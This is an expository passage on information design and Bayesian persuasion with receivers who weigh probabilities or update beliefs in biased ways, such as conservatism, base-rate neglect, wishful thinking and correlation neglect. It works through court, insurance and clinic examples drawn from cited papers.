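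Chen shows that the sender can still compute the best scheme efficiently. With finitely many states, the value of each action is the largest of a set of linear functions of the belief, at most one for each state. The sender can safely merge messages that recommend the same action if the same linear function gives the receiver's value after each. Labelling messages by action and function turns the sender's problem into a linear programme whose size grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. The same method works for any receiver whose linear functions the sender can list. If a compact rule defines the functions without listing them, finding the best scheme can be NP-hard even when the receiver has only two actions, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

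The sender may be the one who weighs probabilities unevenly. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (2026) includes a problem in which the sender's preferences follow Menahem Yaari's dual theory, so they are linear in payments but not in probabilities. This would not change the prosecutor's choice of scheme in the court example, because a prosecutor with only two possible payoffs wants the highest probability of conviction under any increasing weighting function. With three or more payoffs, the weights can change which scheme the sender prefers.

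In all these models the receiver's attitude to risk is fixed, and the sender adapts to it. In *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion*, Liu (2026) lets that attitude change in response to information. The receiver starts with a tail-risk measure like Chen's, applied to losses, and revises it after learning the state. The revision must be consistent with the original measure, so the sender can influence it by changing the receiver's beliefs beforehand.

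For example, suppose an insurer judges risk by the average of the worst tenth of all cases, all of which occur in stormy years. If it believes that half of all years are stormy, the worst tenth overall is the worst fifth of stormy years, so it averages over that fifth when a stormy year arrives. If a message has lowered its probability of a stormy year to a quarter, it averages over the worst two-fifths instead. This larger group includes more of the milder storms, so the insurer perceives less risk in a stormy year than it would have without the message.

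A sender who wants the insurer to perceive less risk does not always gain by designing the information the insurer receives. The posteriors must still average to the prior, so any message that makes storms seem rarer requires another that makes them seem more common. Liu derives conditions under which the gain from the first message outweighs the loss from the second. Liu also applies the analysis to reinsurance, with the reinsurer as the sender, and finds that designing the information helps the reinsurer in only some of the settings examined.

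## Receivers who update wrongly

A receiver who weighs probabilities unevenly may still know the correct probabilities, but other receivers get the probabilities themselves wrong. They share the sender's prior and know the signalling scheme, but their posterior after a message differs from the one Bayes' rule gives. Some update too little, some partly ignore the prior, and some lean towards what they would like to be true. De Clippel and Zhang found a single method that handles many such errors, as well as mismatched priors and decision weights.

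### A fixed function of the correct posterior

Suppose a message would lead a correct Bayesian to the posterior μ but leads the receiver to D(μ). The function D may depend on the prior, but not on the scheme that produced the message. De Clippel and Zhang say that such an updating rule systematically distorts beliefs. They assume that the sender updates correctly, so after each message the sender believes μ and the receiver believes D(μ).

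They also give a test for whether a rule belongs to this class, which is that the receiver's belief after a message must depend only on the relative likelihoods of that message in the different states. In the court example, the prosecutor's best investigation returns g for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. A second investigation might return g for half of the guilty and 3/14 of the innocent. The ratio of the guilty rate to the innocent rate is the same in both, so a judge whose rule passes the test holds the same belief after g in either case.

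Some updating errors cannot be described as a function of the correct posterior. Suppose a judge starts with a belief of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and learns nothing from an investigation unless every possible result would settle the case. If the investigation always reveals the truth, a guilty result makes the judge certain of guilt. If it proves guilt for half of the guilty defendants and is inconclusive about everyone else, the judge ignores the proof and stays at 0.3. The correct posterior after proof of guilt is 1 in both cases, but the judge's beliefs differ. The same problem arises with a receiver who sometimes misreads unwelcome evidence as welcome, because one correct posterior can then lead to two different beliefs.

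For rules that pass, the sender's problem changes very little. The correct posteriors must still average to the prior. If D is invertible, meaning that no two correct posteriors lead to the same belief, this condition can be written in terms of the receiver's posteriors rₘ:

Σ P(m) D⁻¹(rₘ) = μ₀, summing over messages m.

In words, undo the distortion and then take the average. The receiver's own posteriors need not average to anything in particular.

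Concavification works for the same reason. The sender can choose the same spreads of correct posteriors as before, and D changes only what the receiver does at each posterior. So the plot shows, for each correct posterior μ, the sender's expected payoff from the action the receiver takes when believing D(μ). The rest of the method is unchanged. In the court example, the plot is still a step, located at the correct posterior p* where the judge's belief reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wins 0.3 / p* of the cases if p* is at least 0.3.

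Prior mismatch fits because, in Alonso and Câmara's formula, the receiver's posterior is a fixed function of the sender's. Galperti's surprised receivers also fit because the prior they adopt depends only on whether the evidence contradicts the old one. For a receiver with decision weights, D is the weighting function.

A person might also distort probabilities twice, first in the prior before updating and then in the posterior when choosing. This is also a systematic distortion, and it can change the outcome where a single distortion does not. With Karmarkar's formula and an exponent of 0.6, a judge who distorts only when choosing still convicts 60 percent of defendants. If the judge also distorts the prior, the prosecutor can raise the conviction rate to 72 percent. De Clippel and Zhang remark that little is known about how probability weighting interacts with updating, so it is unclear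 which figure is the better guide.

### Moving too little

A conservative receiver stops somewhere between the prior and the correct posterior:

D(μ) = χμ₀ + (1 − χ)μ,

where χ is between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the error. Notation varies. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, write α for the same weight on the prior.

If the judge puts a weight of 0.8 on the correct posterior and 0.2 on the prior of 0.3, the judge's belief reaches 0.5 when the correct posterior p satisfies 0.06 + 0.8p = 0.5, which gives p = 0.55. The prosecutor can then send g for only 35 percent of innocent defendants instead of 43 percent, and the conviction rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 / 0.55, or 0.545.

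Conservatism pulls every posterior towards the prior by the same proportion, so the receiver's beliefs still average to the prior but cannot reach the extremes. Azrieli and Das prove that a sender can induce a set of posteriors in a conservative receiver exactly when they average to the prior and each gives every state at least χ times its prior probability. This judge's belief in guilt therefore stays between 0.06 and 0.86.

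The upper limit makes a conservative judge very different from a sceptical one. With a sceptical Bayesian, the prosecutor can always win 30 percent of cases by using conclusive evidence. If the conservative judge's threshold is 0.9 instead of 0.5, no evidence is enough to convict, so the prosecutor wins nothing, compared with 33 percent from a judge who updates correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, the prosecutor also wins nothing once the weight on the correct posterior is below 2/7. These limits apply to a single message, and Azrieli and Das also study how a sequence of messages can get past them.

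### Misjudging the prior or the evidence

The most common formula for updating errors gives the prior and the evidence separate exponents. With two states,

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α.

With more states, the receiver multiplies π(m | ω)^β by μ₀(ω)^α in each state and rescales. Bayes' rule is the case in which both exponents are 1. An α below 1 is base-rate neglect, and an α above 1 gives the prior too much weight. A β below 1 means that the receiver infers too little from the evidence, and a β above 1 too much. (This α is neither Azrieli and Das's weight on the prior nor the exponent in Karmarkar's formula.)

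The rule comes from *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (Grether, 1980), which tested psychologists' claim that people ignore base rates when they revise their beliefs. Grether thought the existing evidence was flawed, so he designed a new experiment and restated the claim within a more general model.

To see that Grether's rule is a systematic distortion, note that the likelihood ratio equals the correct posterior odds divided by the prior odds. Substituting gives

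posterior odds = (correct posterior odds)^β × (prior odds)^(α − β),

which does not contain the scheme.

In the court example the prior odds of guilt are 3/7. If the prosecutor sends g for a fraction x of the innocent, the likelihood ratio is 1/x, and the judge convicts as long as (1/x)^β × (3/7)^α is at least 1. The largest possible fraction is therefore

x = (3/7)^(α/β).

| Judge's error | Correct posterior needed | Innocent defendants who get g | Conviction rate |
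|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 43% | 0.600 |
| Conservatism, weight 0.8 on the correct posterior | 0.55 | 35% | 0.545 |
| Base-rate neglect, α = 0.5 | 0.40 | 65% | 0.758 |
| Too much weight on the prior, α = 1.5 | 0.60 | 28% | 0.496 |
| Inferring too little, β = 0.5 | 0.70 | 18% | 0.429 |
| Inferring too much, β = 2 | 0.40 | 65% | 0.758 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only the ratio of the exponents matters, so halving α has the same effect as doubling β. If the exponents are equal, the errors cancel and the prosecutor is back at 60 percent. Equal exponents also describe a judge who updates correctly and then applies Karmarkar's weights, which is why those weights did not move a threshold of 0.5.

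A judge with α = 0.5 treats prior odds of 3/7 as about 0.65, so after any message the judge behaves exactly like a Bayesian who started from a prior of 0.396. A mismatched prior can lie on either side of the sender's, but base-rate neglect always pulls the odds towards even. It therefore helps a sender arguing for something improbable and hurts one arguing for something probable.

Suppose a defence lawyer runs the investigation instead, and the judge will release a defendant before trial only if the probability of innocence is at least 0.9. The prior probability of innocence is 0.7. A judge who updates correctly would release 77.8 percent of defendants under the lawyer's best scheme. A judge with α = 0.5 would release 75.1 percent, because this judge gives too little weight to a prior that favours innocence.

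Suppose there are two states and two actions, the receiver weights the prior correctly, and the sender always wants the same action. If the receiver wouldn't take that action without further evidence, the sender gains when the receiver infers too much from the evidence and loses when the receiver infers too little. The sender has to overcome the prior with evidence, so anything that magnifies the evidence helps.

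*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that the bias can also make a person believe a hypothesis less strongly after seeing evidence for it. Suppose the prior is 0.8, so the prior odds are 4, and the evidence favours the hypothesis by 3 to 2. The correct posterior is 0.86. A person with α = 0.5 shrinks the prior odds to 2 before multiplying by 1.5, which gives odds of 3, or a probability of 0.75. The paper also finds that although such people can overreact to new information, their beliefs are too moderate on average.

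### Silence and the empty message

A correct Bayesian responds the same way to silence and to a message that carries no information, but the two can have opposite effects on a biased receiver.

An empty message has a likelihood ratio of 1, but a judge with α = 0.5 who receives one moves from 0.3 to 0.396, because processing the message makes the judge neglect the base rate. Suppose the threshold for conviction is 0.35. If the prosecutor stays silent, the judge remains at 0.3 and acquits everyone. If the prosecutor presents a file with no information about guilt, the judge convicts everyone. The best scheme gains nothing over an empty message, but it raises the conviction rate from zero to 100 percent compared with silence, which is why de Clippel and Zhang use silence as the baseline.

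An empty message can also hurt the sender. For example, suppose a clinic's patients think a treatment has a 0.8 probability of working and will accept it if that probability is at least 0.78. Without a leaflet, they all accept. If their α is 0.5, a leaflet with no content lowers their belief to 0.67, and they all refuse. Even the best leaflet gets only 91 percent to accept, so the clinic should not hand one out.

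Receivers can also err by shifting the correct posterior μ towards a favourite belief ν* that does not depend on the prior. De Clippel and Zhang model this as D(μ) = χν* + (1 − χ)μ and apply it to customers biased for or against a brand. Suppose buyers have a prior of 0.3 that the product is good and buy if their belief reaches 0.5. If χ is 0.3 and ν* is certainty that the brand is good, an uninformative advertisement takes their belief to 0.51, and all of them buy. If they are equally biased against the brand, they buy only when the correct posterior is at least 0.71, so the seller can sell at most 42 percent of the time. Once χ is above 0.5, buyers biased against the brand will not buy even a product that is proved to be good.

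These cases all assume that the receiver makes the error only when a message arrives. That is plausible if new information draws the receiver's attention away from the base rate, but less plausible if the receiver never had the base rate in mind. A receiver with a mismatched prior or with decision weights already acts on distorted probabilities before hearing anything, so for them an empty message again has the same effect as silence.

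The difference also affects a shortcut for deciding whether persuasion is worthwhile. Under Kamenica and Gentzkow's version, the sender gains from designing a scheme if there is some finding the sender would want to share after learning it privately, and if the receiver is not on the point of switching actions at the prior. De Clippel and Zhang prove that the shortcut still works if D is continuous and an empty message leaves the prior unchanged, as it does under conservatism.

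Base-rate neglect breaks the second condition. Suppose the clinic earns 1 from each patient it treats, and 1.05 from any patient who is at least 99 percent sure that the treatment works. The clinic would gain by sharing conclusive proof, but its best scheme with patients who neglect the base rate earns only 0.91, less than the 1 it earns by staying silent.

### No receiver is best for every sender

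A receiver's errors do not always help the sender. De Clippel and Zhang contrast a stubborn receiver, who never updates and so cannot be persuaded, with a gullible one, who adopts whatever belief the message suggests. They then ask whether errors between these extremes can be ranked.

A sender unambiguously prefers one updating rule to another if, with the states and the prior held fixed, the sender does at least as well under the first for every possible set of actions and payoffs. A rule systematically distorts beliefs if the receiver's belief is a function D(μ) of the correct Bayesian posterior μ. According to one theorem, if two different rules both do this and both distortions are invertible, the sender unambiguously prefers neither. Bayes' rule is one such rule, with D(μ) = μ, so any other invertible distortion helps the sender in some cases and hurts in others, compared with Bayesian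 updating.

The proof builds a situation in which the receiver takes a certain action at only one belief. Suppose the receiver can bet at even odds on guilt, bet at even odds on innocence, or decline to bet. They decline only if they believe the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5. When they decline, the true probability is 0.5 if they are a correct Bayesian and 0.55 if they are the conservative receiver with a weight of 0.8.

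Suppose the sender's payoff is zero unless the receiver declines, in which case the sender gains 1 if the defendant is guilty and loses 1.1 if the defendant is innocent. The sender then expects to gain 0.055 each time the conservative receiver declines, but to lose 0.05 each time a Bayesian does, so with a Bayesian the sender does best to stay silent. The ranking of the two receivers reverses if the sender instead gains 1 when the defendant is innocent and loses 0.9 when the defendant is guilty. The same construction works for any two invertible distortions, because the two receivers always arrive at some shared belief from different correct posteriors.

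The proof relies on an action that is best at only one exact belief, which is contrived, so it gives little indication of how often such reversals happen. De Clippel and Zhang also give a more natural example. A manager must decide whether to pursue a new venture and whether to put Abe or Bob in charge. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad. If Abe gets the job, he earns 1 from a good venture and loses 2 on a bad one, and his interests then match the manager's. Bob would magnify both gains and losses, so the manager prefers him when the probability of a good venture is above 0.8. Abe collects the preliminary information.

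Abe would like to find out the truth, but if he proved that the venture was good, the manager would give the job to Bob. If the manager updates correctly, Abe therefore designs an inquiry whose good result raises the probability that the venture is good only to 0.8. The good result occurs with probability 5/8, and Abe expects to earn 0.25. If the manager is conservative and puts a weight of 0.1 on the prior, a good result can raise the correct posterior to 5/6 while raising the manager's belief only to 0.8. Abe then screens out more of the bad ventures and expects to earn 0.3. If the weight on the prior were 0.4, even proof would raise the manager's belief only to 0.8, so Abe could reveal everything and expect to earn 0.5.

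Abe gains because he cares about the state as well as the manager's action. If the sender cares only about the action, as the prosecutor does, only the receiver's beliefs matter, and some updating rules can be ranked by how good they are for the sender. One rule is at least as good as another for any such sender if it lets the sender induce every spread of beliefs that the other does. By Azrieli and Das's condition, a less conservative receiver (one with a smaller χ) permits every spread that a more conservative one does, and others. A prosecutor therefore never does better with a more conservative judge.

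Even among senders who don't care about the truth, some do better when the receiver neglects base rates and others do better when the receiver follows Bayes' rule. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer are both such senders, but with the same prior and the same biased judge, the prosecutor does better than with a Bayesian judge and the lawyer does worse.

The theorem does not apply to the stubborn receiver, whose D maps every correct posterior to the prior and so cannot be inverted. Any sender does at least as well with a Bayesian receiver as with a stubborn one, because the sender can always leave the Bayesian uninformed. The theorem also does not cover updating rules outside the class. For example, De Clippel and Zhang note that a receiver who ignores the correlation between the parts of a message is at least as good for the sender as a Bayesian in every problem.

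### Why a recommendation may not be enough

If the receiver updates correctly by Bayes' rule, a sender never needs more than one message per action. The sender may need more if the receiver infers too much, as in an insurance case adapted from an example by de Clippel and Zhang.

A fire was caused by faulty wiring, a gas leak or arson, each with a prior probability of 1/3. The insurer pays if it thinks the probability of arson is at most 0.2. The policyholder commissions a report that always names the true cause if the fire was an accident. If it was arson, the report blames the wiring or the gas with equal probability.

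When the reported cause is wiring, the correct probability of arson is still 1/3. But suppose the insurer follows Grether's rule with α = 1 and β = 2, and so squares the likelihoods. This report has a likelihood of 1 if the wiring was at fault and 1/2 if the fire was arson. Squaring turns these into 1 and 1/4, so the insurer puts the probability of arson at 0.2 and pays. The same happens when the reported cause is gas, so the insurer pays the policyholder every time.

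If the two reports are merged into a single message, "pay", that message arrives whatever the cause, so its likelihood is 1 in every state. Squaring the likelihood leaves it at 1, so the insurer still thinks arson has a probability of 1/3 and refuses to pay. With one message for paying and one for refusing, the policyholder can be paid at most 90 percent of the time. Naming a specific cause helps the policyholder because the insurer overreacts to that information.

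When the sender merges two messages, the new correct posterior lies on the straight line between the two old ones. If D maps straight lines to straight lines, the receiver's new belief also lies between their two old beliefs, so an action that was best at both is still best. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, for an invertible D and at least three states, recommendations are sufficient if and only if D has this property. Conservatism, prior mismatch and pure base-rate neglect all have it, but Grether's rule lacks it whenever β differs from 1. The judge who weighed the neighbour and the lodger as separate suspects followed Grether's rule with both exponents at 0.6.

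With only two states, recommending actions is enough whenever the receiver's belief rises with the correct belief. If a best scheme exists, a sender facing a systematic distortion never needs more messages than there are states, however many actions there are.

### Wishful thinking

The errors so far do not depend on what the receiver stands to gain or lose, but wishful thinking does. Azrieli and Das cite a model in which the receiver biases a belief, despite a penalty for doing so, whenever this raises the receiver's expected payoff.

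In a standard version, the receiver chooses an action a and a belief η together. They want a high expected payoff under η but pay a cost that grows with the distance between η and the correct posterior μ. If relative entropy, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, sets that cost, the chosen belief is proportional to

μ(ω) exp(ρ u(a, ω)),

where ρ is the strength of the wishfulness. The receiver inflates the probability of states in which the chosen action pays well. In their choices, they behave like a correct Bayesian whose payoffs are exp(ρu) instead of u. Since the exponential function magnifies high payoffs most, a wishful receiver takes more risks.

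The buyer in the earlier example gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 on a bad one and gets 0 from not buying. Wishfulness lowers this buyer's threshold from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + e^ρ), which is 0.38 for ρ = 0.5. At a prior of 0.3, the seller's success rate rises from 60 to 79 percent. At the threshold, the buyer's belief that the product is good jumps from 0.38 to 0.62, because a buyer just below it does not intend to buy and so has no reason to fool themselves.

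Wishful thinking also makes it harder to persuade people to take precautions. Suppose getting vaccinated has a utility of −1 because it is inconvenient, while staying unvaccinated has a utility of −2 for a person at high risk and 0 for a person at low risk. A correct Bayesian accepts the vaccine if the probability of high risk is at least 0.5. A wishful thinker with ρ = 0.5 accepts it only if the probability is at least 0.62, because believing the risk is low makes them feel better only if they stay unvaccinated. With a prior of 0.3, a health agency's success rate in persuading people to get vaccinated falls from 60 to 48 percent.

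With two actions and two states, wishful thinking makes an action easier to induce if it has both the highest possible payoff and the wider gap between its good and bad outcomes. If one action has the highest payoff and the other has the wider gap, the result depends on ρ. Mild wishfulness makes the action with the wider gap easier to induce, because a small change of belief then brings the most pleasure, while strong wishfulness does the same for the action with the highest payoff. In the court example, both verdicts offer the judge the same best and worst payoffs, so the threshold stays at 0.5.

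### Moving as little as possible

In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) model a person who learns that an event has occurred and adopts the belief closest to their prior among those consistent with the event. The person's own measure of distance determines the updating rule. Some measures give Bayes' rule, and another gives Grether's. Conservatism requires an extension in which the person averages the closest consistent belief with the prior.

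Inertial updating therefore does not favour any particular action. Dominiak and colleagues ask how the sender's best scheme depends on the receiver's updating rule. They consider two actions, two messages and a sender who always wants the same action, and assume that the receiver's belief in each state is proportional to g(prior probability) × f(likelihood of the message). The general form of the best scheme depends on how f curves and not on g, although g affects how much the sender can achieve.

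In their example, the receiver gets 1 from acting in the best state, −1/2 in a middling one and −1 in the worst. The prior probabilities are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. If the receiver is a correct Bayesian, the sender recommends acting every time in the best state, two times in three in the middling state and never in the worst, and the receiver acts with probability 3/7. If the receiver squares the likelihoods, the sender does better by recommending action two times in three in the middling state and one time in three in the worst, and the probability of acting rises to 4/7. Squaring shrinks small likelihoods the most, so a little misinformation in each bad state deters the receiver less than a lot in one. If the receiver takes the square root instead, the sender again concentrates on the middling state, and the probability falls to 1/3.

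Halving a message's likelihood in every state leaves the correct posterior unchanged, but it can change the receiver's belief unless f is a power function, as in Grether's rule. A rule with any other f is not a systematic distortion, so concavification over correct posteriors does not apply.

Ordinary straight-line distance gives a rule of this kind. The receiver takes the probability of the states that the message rules out and divides it equally among the states that remain. In the court example, a state is a combination of the defendant's guilt or innocence and a message, such as "guilty and g". After a message m, the judge's belief in guilt is the prior probability of "guilty and m" plus half the prior probability of a message other than m.

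The effect of this error on the prosecutor depends on how probable guilt must seem before the judge convicts. If the threshold is 0.5, the prosecutor still wins 60 percent of cases. At 0.75 the prosecutor wins none, compared with 40 percent under Bayes' rule, because even proof of guilt raises the judge's belief only to 0.65. Thresholds below 0.5 become easier to reach. At 0.4, the prosecutor could win 75 percent of cases before a Bayesian judge, but can win all of them before this one by tossing a coin and reporting the result. The coin lands heads in half of all cases, made up of 15 percent with a guilty defendant and 35 percent with an innocent one. After hearing "heads", the judge splits the other 50 percent equally between guilt and innocence, and so puts the probability of guilt at 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.4, the same as after hearing "tails".

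## Biased receivers and more than one message

A prosecutor can present the results of an investigation all at once or in stages. If the judge is a correct Bayesian and the prosecutor has committed to a scheme, the choice makes no difference.

Suppose a first investigation produces the result m₁. The prosecutor then runs a second, whose design may depend on m₁, and it produces m₂. The judge decides after seeing both. By Bayes' rule, the judge's final probability of each state ω is proportional to

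π₁(m₁ | ω) × π₂(m₂ | ω, m₁) × μ₀(ω).

If the prosecutor instead sent both results in a single report, with probability equal to the product of the two probabilities, the judge would reach the same belief equally often. One message can therefore achieve anything a sequence can, so the prosecutor still wins at most 60 percent of cases. Azrieli and Das credit this observation to an early version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper.

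The argument fails if the receiver makes an error each time a message arrives. In the main models of this kind, the receiver uses the belief formed after one message as the prior for the next, makes the same error again, and acts only after the last message.

### Empty messages and base-rate neglect

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) studies the court example with a judge who follows Grether's rule. If the judge neglects the base rate (α = 0.5, β = 1), the prosecutor wins 75.8 percent of cases with one message.

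Suppose the prosecutor first files an empty report. This moves the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.396, or odds of 0.65. When the real report arrives, the judge neglects this new prior too and treats the odds as 0.81. The prosecutor can then send g for 81 percent of innocent defendants instead of 65 percent, which raises the conviction rate to 86.6 percent.

Kobayashi proves that with two steps the prosecutor can do no better than leave the first one empty. Evidence presented in the first step would lose force, because the judge would treat it as part of the prior and neglect it too. With n messages, all of them empty except the last, the prosecutor can send g for a fraction

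x = (3/7)^(αⁿ/β)

of innocent defendants. If α is below 1, this fraction approaches 1 as n grows, so the prosecutor eventually wins almost every case.

A judge who gives the prior too much weight moves the other way. With α = 1.5, an empty first message lowers the belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.22, and the prosecutor could then win only 40 percent of cases, compared with 49.6 percent from a single message. The prosecutor can avoid this loss by presenting all the evidence in the first message and leaving the second empty. The first message takes the judge's belief to either 0 or 0.5, and the empty one changes neither, because zero odds and even odds stay the same when raised to the power α. The prosecutor still wins 49.6 percent of cases, and Kobayashi proves that no two-step scheme does better.

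Base-rate neglect pulls the judge's belief back towards 0.5 with each message. Extra messages therefore help the prosecutor, who needs a belief of 0.5, and hurt the defence lawyer, who needs a belief in innocence of 0.9. With α = 0.5, the lawyer's best release rate falls from 75.1 percent to 74.1 percent when the judge processes two messages instead of one.

Kobayashi calls near-certain conviction after many empty messages extreme, says it seems unnatural in some contexts, and suggests limiting the number of steps or using a different updating rule. It is hard to believe that a judge would come to see guilt and innocence as equally likely just by reading many irrelevant files.

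### Rules for which timing does not matter

Some biased receivers reach the same belief whether they process several signals together or one after another, so the sender has no reason to care about timing. Cripps, in *Divisible Updating*, calls updating rules with this property divisible. A divisible rule amounts to converting the prior to a different scale, applying Bayes' rule there, and converting the result back.

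Under Grether's rule, with L₁ and L₂ for the likelihood ratios of two successive messages, the final odds are

L₂^β × L₁^(αβ) × (prior odds)^(α²).

If α = 1, this is (L₁L₂)^β times the prior odds, which is what the receiver would have concluded from a single message combining the two. Otherwise the earlier message counts for less than the later one if α < 1 and more if α > 1, so Grether's rule is divisible only when α = 1. A sender therefore cannot use timing to exploit a receiver who over- or underreacts to evidence but weighs the prior correctly.

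Kobayashi proves that, among well-behaved systematic distortions, only divisible rules make one step and two steps equally good for every sender. The proof assumes that conclusive evidence leaves the receiver with the same belief whatever the prior was. Yang and Yang (2026) use a different method in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* to show a similar result, that if a rule is not divisible, some sender does strictly better with several stages than with one.

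Conservatism violates Kobayashi's assumption because a conservative receiver's belief after conclusive proof still depends on the prior. But Cripps also shows that a divisible rule whose posteriors average to the prior must be Bayes' rule. A conservative receiver's posteriors average to the prior after any one message, so conservatism can't be divisible. Kobayashi proves in a separate theorem that, for every degree of conservatism, some sender gains from a second step.

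### Repeating the evidence to a conservative receiver

These theorems show that some sender gains, but that sender could have very unusual preferences. Azrieli and Das start from familiar preferences and ask when a sequence of messages is worth more than the best single message. Their receivers never become certain of anything, but they approach the correct belief if the sender repeats the same information often enough. Conservative receivers have both properties.

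The first benefit to the sender is that repeating a message can move a conservative receiver further than sending it once. If the judge gives the prior a weight of 0.2 and the threshold for conviction is 0.9, one proof of guilt raises the judge's belief to only 0.86, but a second raises it to 0.97. By proving guilt twice, the prosecutor can convict all the guilty defendants, who make up 30 percent of the total.

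The second benefit is that the prosecutor gets another chance when the first message fails. With a threshold of 0.5, the best single message convicts 54.5 percent of defendants and proves the rest innocent, but the judge still gives each of the rest a 0.06 probability of guilt. The prosecutor can order another investigation that would return g for every guilty defendant and for 4 percent of innocent ones. The prosecutor knows that all the remaining defendants are innocent, but the judge does not, and a g raises the judge's belief from 0.06 to 0.5, just enough to convict. The conviction rate rises to 56.4 percent.

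Azrieli and Das prove that this works for every sender who always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions, provided the receiver's prior always lies within the range spanned by their possible posteriors. This condition ensures that the best single message sometimes fails, so the sender has something to gain from later messages.

However long the sequence, the conservative judge never becomes easier to convince than a Bayesian. Consider only the innocent defendants, and track the odds of guilt in the judge's mind. Under Bayes' rule, a message cannot raise these odds on average when the defendant is innocent. A conservative judge averages the old and new probabilities, which never produces higher odds than averaging the old and new odds would, so their odds cannot rise on average either. They start at 3/7, so they can end at 1 or more for at most 3/7 of innocent defendants. That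 gives the familiar ceiling of 60 percent. (Azrieli and Das apply a similar argument to probabilities instead of odds, which would give a looser ceiling of 72 percent here.)

A sender with different preferences can do better with biased receivers than with Bayesian ones. Suppose a company wants to maximize investors' average belief that its product works, and the prior is 0.5. One message cannot raise the average for Bayesian investors, or for conservative ones who give the prior a weight of 0.5. But in a construction by Azrieli and Das, the company first reveals whether the product works, which moves the conservative investors' belief to 0.25 or 0.75. The company stops if the news is bad and proves it again if the news is good, raising belief from 0.75 to 0.875. The average is then 0.5625, and it approaches 0.625 as the company keeps repeating the proof.

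The company and the investors started with the same prior, but the investors' conservatism created a prior mismatch after the first message. The company knows that the product works, while the investors are only 75 percent sure. The company gains because it can expect further evidence to raise their belief.

The company can do slightly better with a first message that clears every working product and about 41.5 percent of the faulty ones. The company stops if the product fails this test and otherwise continues as before. The average then approaches 0.635. Azrieli and Das do not know the best scheme, even for this simple case. They show only that the average cannot exceed 0.75, because when the product is faulty, the investors' final belief cannot exceed the prior on average.

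Finding the best scheme is difficult because concavification no longer works. Suppose the same investors see two test results, each right 75 percent of the time. If one is good and the other bad, the correct posterior is 0.5. But the investors' posterior is 0.491 if the good result came first and 0.509 if it came second, so the correct posterior no longer determines what they believe.

Azrieli and Das also find gains for senders with the preferences in Crawford and Sobel's model, who want the receiver's estimate to be somewhat above or below the truth. This result and the one about senders like the company both require that the receiver's errors not all push beliefs in the same direction. If the sender wants exactly what the receiver wants, a sequence of messages helps whenever the best single message does worse than full information would. For example, a doctor may have to repeat a diagnosis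 before a cautious patient will act on it, and the patient benefits from the repetition.

### Does the error repeat?

All these gains require the receiver to make the error after each message and take the resulting belief as a new prior. Azrieli and Das consider a receiver who updates correctly throughout and distorts the belief only once, at the end. A sequence of messages then gains the sender no more than a single message. They also consider a receiver who mixes each new posterior with the original prior instead of the latest belief. Repeated proof would never raise such a judge's belief above 0.86, so it could not reach a threshold of 0.9.

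Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tested whether people treat their latest belief as a new prior. Participants saw four signals in turn and reported a belief after each. They also updated from numerical priors that the experimenter gave them, so Sarnoff could compare their responses to the same signal from the same starting belief. Beliefs formed in sequence were up to 15 percentage points more extreme than those formed from the given priors, and Grether's rule fitted poorly after the first signal. Participants seemed to judge the signals as a group. These results cast doubt on the size of the predicted gains, especially those from long runs of empty messages.

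### Mistaking copies for independent evidence

A receiver can also make mistakes when combining many messages. Suppose ten experts testify that a defendant is guilty, and all ten rely on the same laboratory test. A judge with correlation neglect knows how accurate each expert is but treats their reports as independent, and so counts the test ten times. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin study what a committed sender can achieve with such a receiver.

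In the court example, suppose the prosecutor presents m copies of one result. If the test returns g for every guilty defendant and for a fraction x of innocent ones, the judge multiplies the prior odds by 1/x once for each copy and convicts if x is at most (3/7)^(1/m). De Clippel and Zhang point out that a receiver who sees only exact copies behaves as if following Grether's rule with α = 1 and β = m. The table compares this error with the base-rate neglect described above.

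| Number of messages | Conviction rate, copies and correlation neglect | Conviction rate, base-rate neglect (α = 0.5), all but the last message empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 93.0% |
| 5 | 89.1% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 94.3% | 99.9% |

Copies are enough if the sender wants the receiver to hold the same belief in every state. Levy and colleagues' main result is that a sender with enough signals can also give the receiver a different belief in each state, including beliefs that contradict the truth.

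### Leading the receiver to the wrong answer

Their example has two equally likely states, A and B. The receiver bets on A if A's probability is at least 2/3, bets on B if A's probability is at most 1/3, and otherwise does not bet. The sender wants the receiver to bet on the wrong state.

With one signal, the sender does best with a signal that is right two-thirds of the time, which makes the receiver bet wrongly in one case out of three. Two copies of a weaker signal raise the share of wrong bets to 41 percent. More copies can never raise it above 50 percent, because a signal that makes the receiver lean towards A must occur more often when A is true.

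The sender can do better by making the signals disagree. Suppose there are three reports, each right two-thirds of the time. When A is true, all three name A half the time, and the other half, one names A and two name B. Each report is then right with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔, as the receiver believes. After seeing two reports for B and one for A, the receiver cancels the report for A against one of the reports for B and bets on B because of the remaining report. The sender does the same with A and B swapped when B is true. The receiver now bets wrongly half the time.

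With ten reports that are each right 60 percent of the time, the sender can raise the receiver's error rate to two-thirds. When A is true, all ten reports name A in a third of cases, and only four name A in the rest. The receiver is misled whenever only four name A, but the unanimous cases keep each report's overall accuracy at the level the receiver expects.

As the number of reports grows, the sender can make each one less informative. A receiver who thinks that hundreds of weak reports are independent expects their total to fall within a narrow range, and so draws a strong conclusion from a small deviation. The sender needs only a slight majority for the wrong state, which is nearly compatible with each report's accuracy, so the unanimous cases can become rare. Levy and colleagues extend this to any number of states. With n states and m reports, each report indicates the true state with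 probability 1/n + 1/√m. In each state, the sender finds the mixture of reports that would lead the receiver to the desired belief and sends it with a probability that approaches 1 as m grows.

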